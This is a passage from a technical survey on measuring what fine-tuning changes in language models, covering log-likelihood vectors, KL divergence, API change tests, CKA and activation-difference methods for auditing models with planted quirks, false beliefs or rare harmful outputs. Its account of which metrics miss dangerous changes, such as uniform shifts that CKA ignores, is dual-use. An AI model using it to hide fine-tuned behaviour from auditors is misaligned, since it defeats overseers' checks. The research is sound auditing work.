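Scoring fixed text from elsewhere avoids sampling and can include harmful answers that neither model would produce. It can't show a change in anything the text doesn't contain, and even the direction of the result can be hard to interpret. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, scored answers from two instruction datasets, Tulu 3 and Infinity-Instruct. Training Qwen2.5-7B on Tulu 3 data raised the average log-likelihood of the Tulu 3 answers by 43.3 and lowered that of the Infinity-Instruct answers by 9.9, as expected. But when Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B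 went from its SFT checkpoint to its DPO checkpoint, the average fell on both datasets, by 24.0 on Tulu 3 and 32.1 on Infinity-Instruct. DPO only requires the accepted answer to become more likely relative to the rejected one, so a lower likelihood for good answers doesn't mean the training failed.

### Log-likelihood vectors

Instead of averaging the scores on a fixed set of texts, researchers can keep them all. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) describes each of 1,018 models by its log-likelihoods on the same 10,000 passages, taken from a public training corpus called the Pile. Subtracting a model's average score from each entry gives a centred vector $\xi$, and for $N$ texts

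$$\mathrm{KL}(p_i, p_j) \approx \frac{1}{2N}\lVert \xi_i - \xi_j \rVert^2$$

The right-hand side is half the variance of the log-probability ratio across the texts. The approximation assumes that both models are close to the distribution the texts came from, and it can be very inaccurate when one behaviour shifts a lot. In the refusal example, it gives 0.12 if the texts have the base model's mix of refusals and compliance, and 1.46 if they have the fine-tuned model's mix. The true divergences are 0.42 and 0.90, respectively.

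Oyama and colleagues adapted the method to chat models by computing the log-likelihood of each answer given its prompt. They chose likelihoods partly because distances between output embeddings also reflect the randomness of sampling and variation in the embeddings. In a second version, they subtracted the answer's log-likelihood without the prompt to measure how strongly the answer depends on the prompt. Maps of models made with the second version sometimes matched the training data better. For the DPO model, the measure of dependence on the prompt rose by 2.4 on Tulu 3, even though the likelihood of the answers given their prompts fell.

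Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, compared 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models on the Pile passages. The median divergence was 0.40 bits per byte of text. Two randomly chosen models of the same type differed by 0.95. Quantisation to 8 bits, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, produced a median of 0.44 in 50 popular models, so compressing a model can change it about as much as fine-tuning does.

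The direction of the change is more informative. When Llama 2 models were quantised, the vectors of their log-likelihood changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to each other, compared with 0.67 among models picked without regard to type. Cosine similarity works better here than between two texts because each vector describes how a model changed.

In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) used these vectors to map 757 models they had fine-tuned. They computed each model's log-likelihoods on 150 questions from each of 13 evaluation tasks, then reduced the resulting 1,950-number vectors to two dimensions. The models grouped almost perfectly by base model and only weakly by training dataset. Over ten passes through the training data, models moved towards a shared region whatever they were trained on.

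The map shows each model's absolute position, which depends mostly on the base model and can obscure the effect of the training data. An investigator with both checkpoints can subtract the base model's vector from the fine-tuned model's to see what changed. Choosing texts closer to the suspected training data should also help. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) averages the scores within each domain of text and uses the averages to choose how much of each domain to train on. The same averages would show which domains fine-tuning had made more or less likely.

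### Perplexity and content similarity as predictors

Harada and colleagues ran their experiments mainly to find out what makes a dataset useful for SFT. They used 12 base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, developed mainly for English, Chinese or Japanese, and ten English datasets covering general instructions, code, mathematics and older language-processing tasks. Most of the 1,070 runs used 1,000 examples. Some runs updated all the weights, and others used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The researchers tested the fine-tuned models on 12 benchmarks and report mainly on ten of the base models.

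One candidate predictor was the perplexity of the training data under the base model, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

If a model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the answer has a perplexity of about 4.5, roughly as uncertain as choosing each token from four or five equally likely ones. Across many models and tasks, datasets with lower perplexity led to clearly larger improvements.

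The other candidate was similarity of content between the training data and the benchmark. The researchers measured it with BERTScore, which uses embeddings from the encoder BERT-base to match each token in one text to the most similar token in the other. Its correlation with the average improvement was 0.112, which was not statistically significant and would explain about 1% of the variance. They report the perplexity result separately for each model and task, without an overall coefficient, so it is hard to say exactly how much better perplexity did.

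The result also doesn't rule out all embeddings, because BERT-base is much older than the encoders people now use for search, and BERTScore compares tokens instead of producing one vector per text. Subject matter also had some effect, since maths data particularly improved maths scores. Perplexity has complications too, because it depends on how a model divides text into tokens, and the ten datasets differed in many other ways, including average length, which ranged from 22 to 397 words.

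Still, unlike text similarity, perplexity depends on the base model. This matters because Harada and colleagues found that the effects of training datasets varied considerably between models.

Perplexity predicted the benefit of a whole dataset here. It doesn't identify which examples are responsible for a particular behaviour, which requires gradients of the likelihood. Low perplexity also doesn't imply a large change in the model. Text to which the base model assigns very low probability may well move the weights further, but in a direction that doesn't improve any benchmark score.

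### Detecting small changes from log-probabilities

The probabilities of a single token can reveal very small changes. The test by Chauvin and colleagues, which did better than text comparison in the previous section, uses just the letter "x" as its prompt. The tester requests one output token ten times from each model, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. The test statistic is the average difference between the two models' mean log-probabilities, and a permutation test gives the p-value. Repetition is necessary because the same model can return slightly different values for the same request, depending on what else the server is processing. When comparing two checkpoints, it is useful to check for this noise by scoring the base model twice.

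The test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Its overall AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test based on accuracy on 100 algebra questions. Running it hourly for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, against $146 for the text comparison and $332 for the algebra test. LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect with any method. In one small model, the first LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

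Text-only tests can come close if the prompts are chosen well. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* looks for prompts on which a model's top two tokens are almost tied, so a tiny change in the weights can break the tie. The tester then samples at the lowest temperature and checks whether the same tokens appear. At $2.20 a year, the test achieved an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.61 for the best existing text-only test at that price. Its AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87. Even crude text features can work if there is enough text. In *You've Changed* (2025), word counts helped detect differences of 3–5% in the share of a collection that came from a different model.

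These tests matter most to people without the weights, who may not have access to probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities, and those endpoints did so for just 5 to 20 tokens at a time. The tests also don't show what changed. A shift in the response to "x" could come from new safety training, a different dataset or a change of hardware.

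### Style, side effects and rare failures

Even with full access, summing log-probability ratios over an answer can mislead because common style tokens may dominate the total. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to comply more often and to write in bullet points. If 200 formatting and connecting tokens each have a log-probability ratio of 0.05, they add 10 nats to the sum, while the decision to comply adds 3. Dividing by the answer's length doesn't help, because it shrinks both contributions by the same factor.

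SFT seems especially prone to this. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared models trained on mathematics with their base model. Reinforcement learning mostly shifted logical words such as "But" and "So", while SFT shifted many kinds of tokens, including ones irrelevant to the task.

However, an investigator can't just discard common words. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, compares Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The team scored the trained models' answers under both checkpoints and found almost no difference in the next-token distribution at more than 83% of positions for one training method and 98% for another. They then had the base model write solutions, but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two distributions differed clearly. For the second training method,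 replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens, about 38 per solution, raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 8% to over 25%, matching the trained model. Replacing about 29 tokens in the trained model's solutions with the base model's choices erased the gain.

The tokens with large shifts included ordinary function words, and the swapped tokens often looked interchangeable to a reader. An encoder would probably give the two versions of such a sentence nearly the same embedding, although the choice changes the rest of the solution. Ratios for individual tokens can locate these choices but don't explain why the choices matter.

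A large KL divergence likewise doesn't show which behaviour changed, though it may indicate side effects. It can't show, for example, whether the model lost its knowledge of history or its ability to write code. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths, science questions and tool use, and measured how much worse it became on unrelated benchmarks. The divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variance in this forgetting, and 96% in a small image classifier. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52, and in some cases a larger divergence did not come with more forgetting.

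The most serious problem is that a dangerous change may barely affect the average. In the earlier case, where the probability of a harmful answer rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the base model is only 0.006 nats, about 150 times smaller than in the refusal example. Yet the harmful answer itself has an $R$ of 6.9, more than twice that of compliance, so an investigator who thought to score it would notice the change immediately.

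When nobody knows which answer to score, exaggerating the difference between the models can reveal what changed. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a method called logit-diff amplification, which takes the difference between the models' log-probabilities at each token, extends it beyond one of the models, and generates text from the result. Suppose a single token decides whether the harmful answer appears, and fine-tuning raised its odds a thousandfold, to one in a thousand. Going the same distance again beyond the fine-tuned model raises the odds to about even. ALE instead goes past the base model, to study failures that fine-tuning suppressed. *Diff Mining* (2026), which uses such differences to work out what a model was fine-tuned for, cites earlier work at Goodfire on rare behaviours and a section on the method in Anthropic's safety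 report for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Amplification also exaggerates changes in style, and the rate of a failure in amplified text is not its rate in the real model's output. The same amplification setting affects fine-tuned models differently, so ALE uses KL divergence from the base model to compare how far amplification has moved each one.

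## Measuring the change with CKA and other representation-similarity scores

Likelihoods show how fine-tuning changed a model's predictions, but not where in the network the change happened. To find out, researchers can give both checkpoints the same inputs and compare their activations layer by layer. Each layer produces hundreds or thousands of numbers per token, so they usually reduce the comparison to one score per layer. The most common score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019).

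### How linear CKA works

The investigator runs $n$ inputs through the base model and records one activation vector for each at a chosen layer, for example at the last token of the prompt. These vectors form the rows of a matrix $X$, which has one column per feature. The fine-tuned model's activations on the same inputs form a second matrix, $Y$. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

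$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where each norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

CKA can equivalently be defined as the cosine between two tables of dot products, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) points out. The matrix $XX^\top$ holds the dot product between every pair of inputs in the base model, and $YY^\top$ holds the same for the fine-tuned model. CKA therefore compares how the two models arrange the whole set of inputs, without directly comparing each input's old activation with its new one. A score of 1 means that the arrangements match apart from rotation, overall scale and position.

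Take three inputs with base activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Both columns already have a mean of zero. Suppose fine-tuning sets the second column to zero, which leaves (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−1, 0). Then $\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2$ is 5, the norms in the denominator are $\sqrt{10}$ and 2, and

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{5}{2\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.79$$

Half the features are gone, and any later computation that relied on the second one has lost its input, yet the score is still fairly high.

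Suppose a model's activations for three inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and fine-tuning adds (5, 5) to each, giving (6, 5), (5, 6) and (4, 4). CKA subtracts the column means before comparing the two sets, which restores the original matrix, so the score is exactly 1. But the cosine between each input's old and new activations is 0.77 for the first two inputs and −1 for the third.

### What CKA ignores

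Kornblith and colleagues chose these blind spots deliberately. They wanted to compare networks trained from different random starting points, which may learn the same features but store them in different neurons. The score therefore had to be independent of the order of the neurons. CKA meets this requirement because it stays the same under any rotation or reflection of the activations, which includes any reordering of neurons. Changing the overall scale doesn't affect it either, but stretching some directions more than others does. They proved that a score also unaffected by all such stretching would give the same result for any two full-rank sets of activations once a layer had at least as many features as there were inputs.

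Neighbourhood overlap, a common alternative to CKA, is the average share of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. It depends only on which inputs are closest to each other, whereas CKA depends mostly on the largest differences between inputs. The table shows how three scores respond when fine-tuning changes every activation in the same way.

| Change to all activations | Cosine for each input | Linear CKA | Neighbourhood overlap (Euclidean distance) |
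|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same vector | Usually falls | 1 | 1 |
| Rotate | Usually falls | 1 | 1 |
| Double the length | 1 | 1 | 1 |

CKA was designed to compare networks whose neurons don't correspond, but fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so a given neuron normally keeps its place and its rough meaning. CKA ignores rotations, yet if one layer's activations rotate and the next layer's weights don't compensate, the output can change completely. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) makes the general point that a score that ignores a transformation stays at 1 when that transformation is applied, while the network's loss on the transformed activations typically varies greatly. With two checkpoints, an investigator can detect rotations and shifts by computing the distance between $X$ and $Y$ without any alignment.

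CKA's failure to detect a uniform shift is more worrying. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation at a layer, and that vector makes the model more likely to agree with the user, the model may flatter users on every prompt while CKA at that layer stays at 1. Researchers have found nearly uniform shifts after narrow fine-tuning, as the next section describes. CKA may still fall at later layers, because they process the shifted activations nonlinearly. Reporting the distance between the two models' mean activations alongside CKA takes almost no extra work.

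A shift that affects only some inputs changes how the activations are arranged relative to one another, but the score doesn't rise and fall with the number of inputs affected. For example, 1,000 inputs might have activations that vary equally along ten directions, and fine-tuning might move a random subset of those activations along a new direction by a typical activation's distance from the mean.

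| Share of inputs that move | CKA |
|---|---|
| 3% | 0.996 |
| 50% | 0.79 |
| 97% | 0.996 |
| 100% | 1 |

A change that affects 3% of prompts is almost undetectable with this score, as it was with the average similarity of output embeddings. But with this score, a change that affects nearly every prompt is equally hard to detect. The score is most sensitive when the set contains similar numbers of affected and unaffected prompts.

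### Tests of reliability

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested whether similarity scores respond to changes that affect what a network can do. They took the last layer of BERT, a small language model, and deleted its principal components (the directions along which activations vary), starting with those of least variance. After each deletion, they trained a simple classifier to predict a sentence's sentiment from the remaining activations. They counted a change as detectable once the score showed a larger difference than it showed between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

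CKA reached that threshold only after 97% of the components had been deleted. By then, the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where 50% is chance. The Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference, reached it after about 85% had been deleted, when accuracy was 70%.

The formula explains why CKA is so insensitive. Write $\lambda_i$ for the variance along component $i$. The CKA between the original activations and a copy that keeps only some components is

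$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i^2}}$$

CKA squares the variances, so a few large components dominate the score. If one component has a variance of 100 and 99 others have a variance of 1 each, deleting the 99 removes about half the total variance, but the CKA is still 0.995. On a mixed set of prompts, the largest components probably reflect topic, language and format. A change in whether the model refuses could lie along a much smaller component.

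CKA did better on the opposite test, which checks whether a score ignores unimportant differences. When two BERT models were trained from different seeds, CKA could distinguish layer 7 of one from layers 4 and 10 of the other. A score based on canonical correlation analysis gave a larger distance between the two models' layer 7 activations than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model. The Procrustes distance was the most consistent score across Ding and colleagues' larger set of benchmarks. No score did statistically better than chance on one group of tasks, which involved accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data.

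CKA can also exaggerate a change. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took two identical sets of activations and moved the activations for a single input in one set. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), this brought the CKA almost to zero without making the classes harder to separate. They could also alter several layers to produce chosen CKA values while barely changing the network's behaviour. In the example with 1,000 inputs, moving one input far enough would lower the score to about 0.003. It is therefore sensible to recompute CKA without the inputs that have the largest activations.

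CKA scores also depend on the number of inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses a bias that pushes the standard score towards 1 when features outnumber inputs. For two matrices of unrelated random numbers with $p$ features and $n$ inputs, the expected score is roughly $p/(p+n)$. With 4,096 features, that is 0.98 for 100 inputs and 0.29 for 10,000. The bias is smaller for real activations because they vary along fewer directions than random numbers do, but an investigator who uses 100 prompts should still choose a debiased version of CKA.

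Even an unbiased CKA value is hard to interpret. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, unlike the results of model stitching. Stitching feeds the output of one network's early layers into another's later layers, usually through a small trained connection, and measures how well the combined network performs. In the paper's experiments on image classifiers, one variant of CKA sometimes differed greatly from the stitching results. Two checkpoints of the same model are easy to stitch because their layers have the same size, so an investigator can first try joining them without a trained connection.

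### Similar scores, different effects

Tonmoy (2026), in *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, tested whether the size of a change in CKA predicts its effect. He mainly used E5-base-v2, a text encoder trained with a contrastive objective for search. He fine-tuned it either by continuing the contrastive training on matching queries and passages from MS MARCO, a search dataset, or by masked language modelling, in which the model predicts hidden words, on MS MARCO passages. He also ran masked language modelling on Wikipedia paragraphs and, separately, added random noise to the weights without training.

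He computed CKA and neighbourhood overlap (with ten neighbours) on a fixed set of 1,000 inputs from MS MARCO. He also measured retrieval on MS MARCO and on NFCorpus, a medical collection, using a score out of 100 that rewards ranking relevant documents near the top. Results for the trained conditions are averaged over three random seeds.

| Change to E5 | CKA with original | Neighbours kept | MS MARCO, points | NFCorpus, points |
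|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, LoRA | 0.884 | 0.597 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Random noise on weights | 0.880 | 0.570 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Contrastive, all weights | 0.854 | 0.569 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Masked words, Wikipedia, LoRA | 0.820 | 0.479 | −9.7 | −11.8 |
| Masked words, MS MARCO, LoRA | 0.807 | 0.434 | −10.2 | −12.7 |

The two LoRA runs on MS MARCO text ended with CKA values of 0.884 and 0.807, but one lost 2.1 points of retrieval score on MS MARCO and the other lost 10.2. Masked language modelling did about the same damage on both sets of text, so unfamiliar text can't explain the difference. Tonmoy preregistered this test and set a loss of at least 5 points as the threshold for blaming the objective.

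He describes the fine-tuned models as matched in geometric change, but they match only loosely. The two most damaged models also have the lowest CKA, and on MS MARCO the models rank in almost the same order by CKA as by loss. CKA clearly doesn't show the size of the loss, which more than triples as CKA falls from 0.854 to 0.820. The evidence is stronger on NFCorpus, where contrastive LoRA training and random noise have nearly the same CKA, at 0.884 and 0.880, but losses of 1.4 and 6.6 points. Contrastive training of all the weights changed the geometry more than the noise did, yet the loss was only 1.6 points.

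The size of the weight update is no better a guide to how fine-tuning changed the model. In another control, Tonmoy replaced the contrastive LoRA update with a random one of the same rank and size in each layer. CKA stayed at 0.9998, and retrieval on MS MARCO didn't change.

Tonmoy's second experiment used BERT, which was originally trained with masked language modelling. Continuing that training on MS MARCO passages preserved 84% of each input's nearest neighbours and raised the NFCorpus score by 1.2 points. Contrastive training preserved only 32% and raised the score by 16 points, from 7 to 23. The larger change came with the larger gain on BERT, whereas the largest changes on E5 came with the largest losses, so knowing how far the representations moved would not tell an investigator whether the model had got better or worse. The BERT comparison used neighbourhood overlap rather than CKA,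 and Tonmoy couldn't run the strict test he had planned because the 84% fell outside the range he had specified for a matched comparison.

This is a single-author study of small encoders, and its results may not carry over to large chat models. Still, retrieval uses the encoder's final vectors directly, so this should be a relatively easy case for a geometric score. In a chat model, middle-layer activations pass through many more layers before they affect the answer.

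Tonmoy regards these scores as detectors of change, and says that they correlate with the size of the effect within one kind of training. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) supports this. It compares language models fine-tuned on clean data with copies fine-tuned on corrupted data, for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. Wrong labels caused the largest falls in CKA and generally did the most harm. Flipping 40% of the sentiment labels lowered the accuracy of Qwen2-0.5B from 94% to 58%, while spelling and grammar errors in the inputs had little effect on accuracy in the same task. The internal activations shifted even on test examples where the model's prediction stayed the same, so a change in representation doesn't imply a visible change in output.

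The choice of inputs also affects the score, so a CKA value means little unless the inputs are reported with it. For the E5 model that Tonmoy trained to predict masked words in MS MARCO passages, CKA was 0.807 on the MS MARCO inputs, 0.829 on Wikipedia paragraphs and 0.738 on NFCorpus passages. For contrastive LoRA training, CKA on NFCorpus was 0.908, and the gap between the two models was more than twice as wide there as on MS MARCO. In an image-and-text model, neighbourhood overlap fell by 67% on images from the fine-tuning data but by only 29% on general images.

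### Which layers change

CKA is more useful for comparing layers within a model than for judging the effect of a change. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) measured how much representations changed at different depths in 240 fine-tuning runs. The runs covered 15 models, including two non-transformers, with about 110 million to 6.9 billion parameters. He ran 290 fixed texts through each model before and after training, averaged the activations over tokens, and compared the before and after averages at seven depths using both CKA and Procrustes distance.

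In 189 of the 190 runs with ordinary training methods, the change increased towards the output. How concentrated it was depended mostly on the architecture. The final layer accounted for 41% of the total change in CKA across the seven depths in BERT-base, 47% in Pythia-160m, 98% in GPT-2 medium and, after rounding, 100% in OPT-125m. Someone who examined only a middle layer of OPT-125m would conclude that fine-tuning had done nothing.

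Later layers may change more because they receive larger updates. Billa tested this by rescaling the updates after every step so that each layer's weights changed by the same proportion. The change still increased with depth in 10 of 12 cases in BERT, OPT and GPT-2, where the attention part of each layer feeds into the second part. It clearly did so in only 2 of 8 cases in Pythia and CodeGen, where the two parts run in parallel. This difference narrowed in larger models. When trained on ordinary next-word prediction with equalized updates, Pythia-160m showed a change that did not vary with depth, while Pythia-1.4B showed a clear increase. The usual pattern therefore comes partly from the size of the updates and partly from the model itself, in proportions that vary with architecture, objective and scale.

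None of these runs used instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the profile for a chat model after preference training could differ. There were also fewer texts (290) than features in each model, which would tend to inflate CKA and make changes look smaller. However, the Procrustes distance gave slopes of the same sign in every ordinary run, so this bias is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

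A low CKA at a late layer doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the weights there. Every layer works on the output of earlier ones, so a change to the weights of layer 5 can alter the activations at layer 30. Copying one layer's fine-tuned weights into the base model and recomputing the later activations would help to distinguish the effect of changes in the late layer's own weights from the effect of changes in earlier layers.

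A low similarity score also doesn't show that a layer is responsible for the new behaviour. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. To find the parts each task depends on, they used edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if one connection inside the network carried the signal from a corrupted input, such as a review with its emotive words masked. Actually replacing the signals in the 400 highest-scoring connections reduced performance by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% for 400 random connections.

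The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, not necessarily the ones where attention patterns had changed most. By CKA, the largest changes came in roughly the last tenth of the network for every model and task. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of an internal change is only weakly related to its causal importance. Their main comparison uses attention patterns, with CKA as a supplementary check, so the evidence against CKA is less direct. They also take a CKA of 1 to mean that fine-tuning left a layer's representation unchanged, but CKA also stays at 1 when fine-tuning shifts or rotates the whole representation uniformly.

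### Activations that barely seem to move

A score computed separately for each input can detect some changes that CKA misses, but a high cosine between old and new activations can also mislead. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks: logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. At the three layers he examined, the average cosine between a token's activations before and after training never fell below 0.96.

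Chopra then passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, many of which have a meaning people can describe. Google had trained this autoencoder on the original Gemma model, and he kept it fixed. After training on logical inference, the cosine similarity at layer 22 was 0.960 between the raw activations but 0.557 between the lists of features. For refusal training, the figures were 0.980 and 0.707.

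Part of the explanation may be that activations often share a large common component. Suppose every activation is the sum of the same vector of length 10 and a perpendicular part of length 2 that is specific to the input. If fine-tuning replaced the specific part with an unrelated one of the same length, the cosine would still be 100/104, or 0.96, so cosine can miss a change in everything that distinguishes the inputs. CKA would register this change because centring removes the common vector, but for the same reason it can miss a change in what the inputs share.

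But the drop to 0.557 isn't a reliable measure of the size of the change. A feature in this type of autoencoder switches off completely below a threshold, so a slight change in the activation can remove it from the list. The autoencoder may also describe the fine-tuned model's activations less accurately than those it was trained on. Adding random noise of the same size to the base model's activations would show how much of the drop comes from these effects. The study covers one small model, and Chopra notes that the pattern may not hold for others.

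Some of the disrupted features had no obvious connection to the task. At layer 22, four of the ten features that most often switched on or off after training on logical inference were about computer code, according to labels assigned by a language model. With so few features, this is a rough indication at best. But a list of features gives an investigator something specific to test, which is an advantage over CKA.

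### Agreement without the same answers

High CKA between two models is weak evidence that they reason alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and checked the main result on two models with at least 70 billion parameters. The models were developed independently, but a similar question about CKA arises when comparing checkpoints of one model.

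The average CKA between models was 0.897 on problems few of them solved and 0.830 on problems most of them solved. It was also higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same answer (0.906). In mathematics, however, CKA was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest that there are fewer correct ways to do arithmetic, so successful models have to work alike, though they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

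Untrained models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. This suggests that much of the similarity comes from the shared transformer design.

Some of these CKA values may be inflated, because each difficulty group contained only about 200 problems and most of these models have thousands of features per layer. Neighbourhood overlap gave the same ordering for difficulty (0.645 on hard problems and 0.584 on easy ones) and for random versus trained models (0.592 versus 0.435), so the ordering is more trustworthy than the exact CKA values.

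### Applying CKA to two checkpoints

An investigator who has both the base model and the fine-tuned one learns the most from CKA by comparing them across layers and sets of prompts. In the OLMo 2 case, where formatting instructions made the model comply with dangerous requests, the investigator could prepare dangerous requests with and without such instructions, along with ordinary questions. Computing CKA on all the prompts together would show whether the fine-tuned model separates these groups differently from the base model. The investigator could also score each group alone to see whether the arrangement of its prompts' representations had changed.

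Each score also needs a reference point, because 0.95 could be a large change at one layer and a negligible one at another. As with output embeddings, a copy fine-tuned on unrelated data can serve as a control. Repeating the real fine-tuning with a different random seed would show how much the score varies between runs. If CKA fell clearly more than in the control from layer 20 onwards, and only when the prompt set included the formatted requests, the investigator would have a good idea of which layers to examine and which prompts to use.

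CKA measures only whether fine-tuning changed how the model arranges the inputs, and at which layer. The same drop in CKA could come from the model complying more, refusing more or merely preparing to write a longer answer. The score has no sign or direction, so it can't distinguish these cases or be matched to a training example that pushed the model one way or the other. To do either, the investigator has to keep the vector from the old activations to the new ones instead of reducing it to a score.

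## Finding the direction of the change in the model's activations

Suppose fine-tuning moves a model's average activation on dangerous requests three units along a direction that represents refusal. If it had moved the activation three units the opposite way, the distance from the base model would be the same, but the model would probably refuse less instead of more. The shift's projection onto the refusal direction, which is its dot product with a vector of length 1 in that direction, is +3 in the first case and −3 in the second. A shift of the same length that affected only formatting would have a projection near 0.

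The distance a model's activations move can also mislead about how much the model has improved. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning moved a model's activations only a sixth to a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did, yet produced a more capable model. Across the project's runs, capability correlated with the direction of the shift from the base model. This is only a correlation, and it comes from one set of experiments.

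### Reading the shift on unrelated text

An investigator who doesn't know what changed has no direction to project onto, but can still try to read the shift itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, do this with a method called the Activation Difference Lens (ADL):

1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and record the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens.
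2. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences over all the samples. This gives one vector $\bar\delta_j$ for each position $j$.
3. Translate each vector into tokens. A technique called Patchscope inserts a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ at the end of a prompt made of repeated words ("cat → cat", for instance), so that the model's next token tends to name whatever the vector stands for.
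4. Steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ to its activations at every position while it answers 20 ordinary chat prompts. A second model looks for the largest multiple that leaves the answers coherent.

The web texts have little in common, so the average is mostly a shift that the fine-tuned model applies to any text. CKA would not detect this shift.

One model in the study, a version of Qwen2.5 7B, had learned to prefer cats from training only on number sequences. Its ten most likely Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer mentioned a "cozy cat coffee". A model trained on risky financial advice gave "stocks", "options" and "investments".

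The researchers tested 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity such as a false belief, a habit of giving bad advice or a secret word. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens at each model's best position were relevant to the training data.

The researchers checked the steering with text embeddings from the smallest Qwen3 Embedding model. They measured the cosine similarity between the steered answers and 500 training examples, and compared it with the similarity between unsteered answers and the training examples, and among the training examples themselves. The steered answers closely resembled the training data. Embeddings suit this check because it tests whether the steered text shares the training data's subject and format. They would be much less useful for telling whether steered medical text gave good or harmful advice. The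 researchers left out the cat model because text about cats doesn't look like a list of numbers.

Minder and colleagues tested whether the results help someone who doesn't already know what a model was fine-tuned for. They gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send a few prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. They then asked the agent what each fine-tuned model had been trained for, and another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5.

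| What the agent had | Broad objective found (grade 2 or more) | Details found (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results only | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. When every training example is about the same subject, a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, the researchers replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation along $\bar\delta$ with the base model's value. This raised the loss on the training data in all three models they examined. On ordinary web text it lowered the loss in two of them, so the constant shift had been making their predictions on that text worse.

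This explanation also suggests that ADL will fail when the training data is varied enough. Adding one web text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. Llama 3.2 1B's belief in the false facts weakened too, but the other two models' belief weakened much less, so a faint trace doesn't mean the model learned little. Broad chat training left minimal traces or none. ADL might therefore find nothing in a case like OLMo 2, where compliance with dangerous requests emerged from a large and varied preference dataset.

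### Describing the change in words or features

Patchscope gives a list of tokens, which the investigator still has to interpret. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) turns the vector into a written description. A natural language autoencoder has one network that describes an activation in words and another that reconstructs the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning trains the two together to make the reconstruction accurate.

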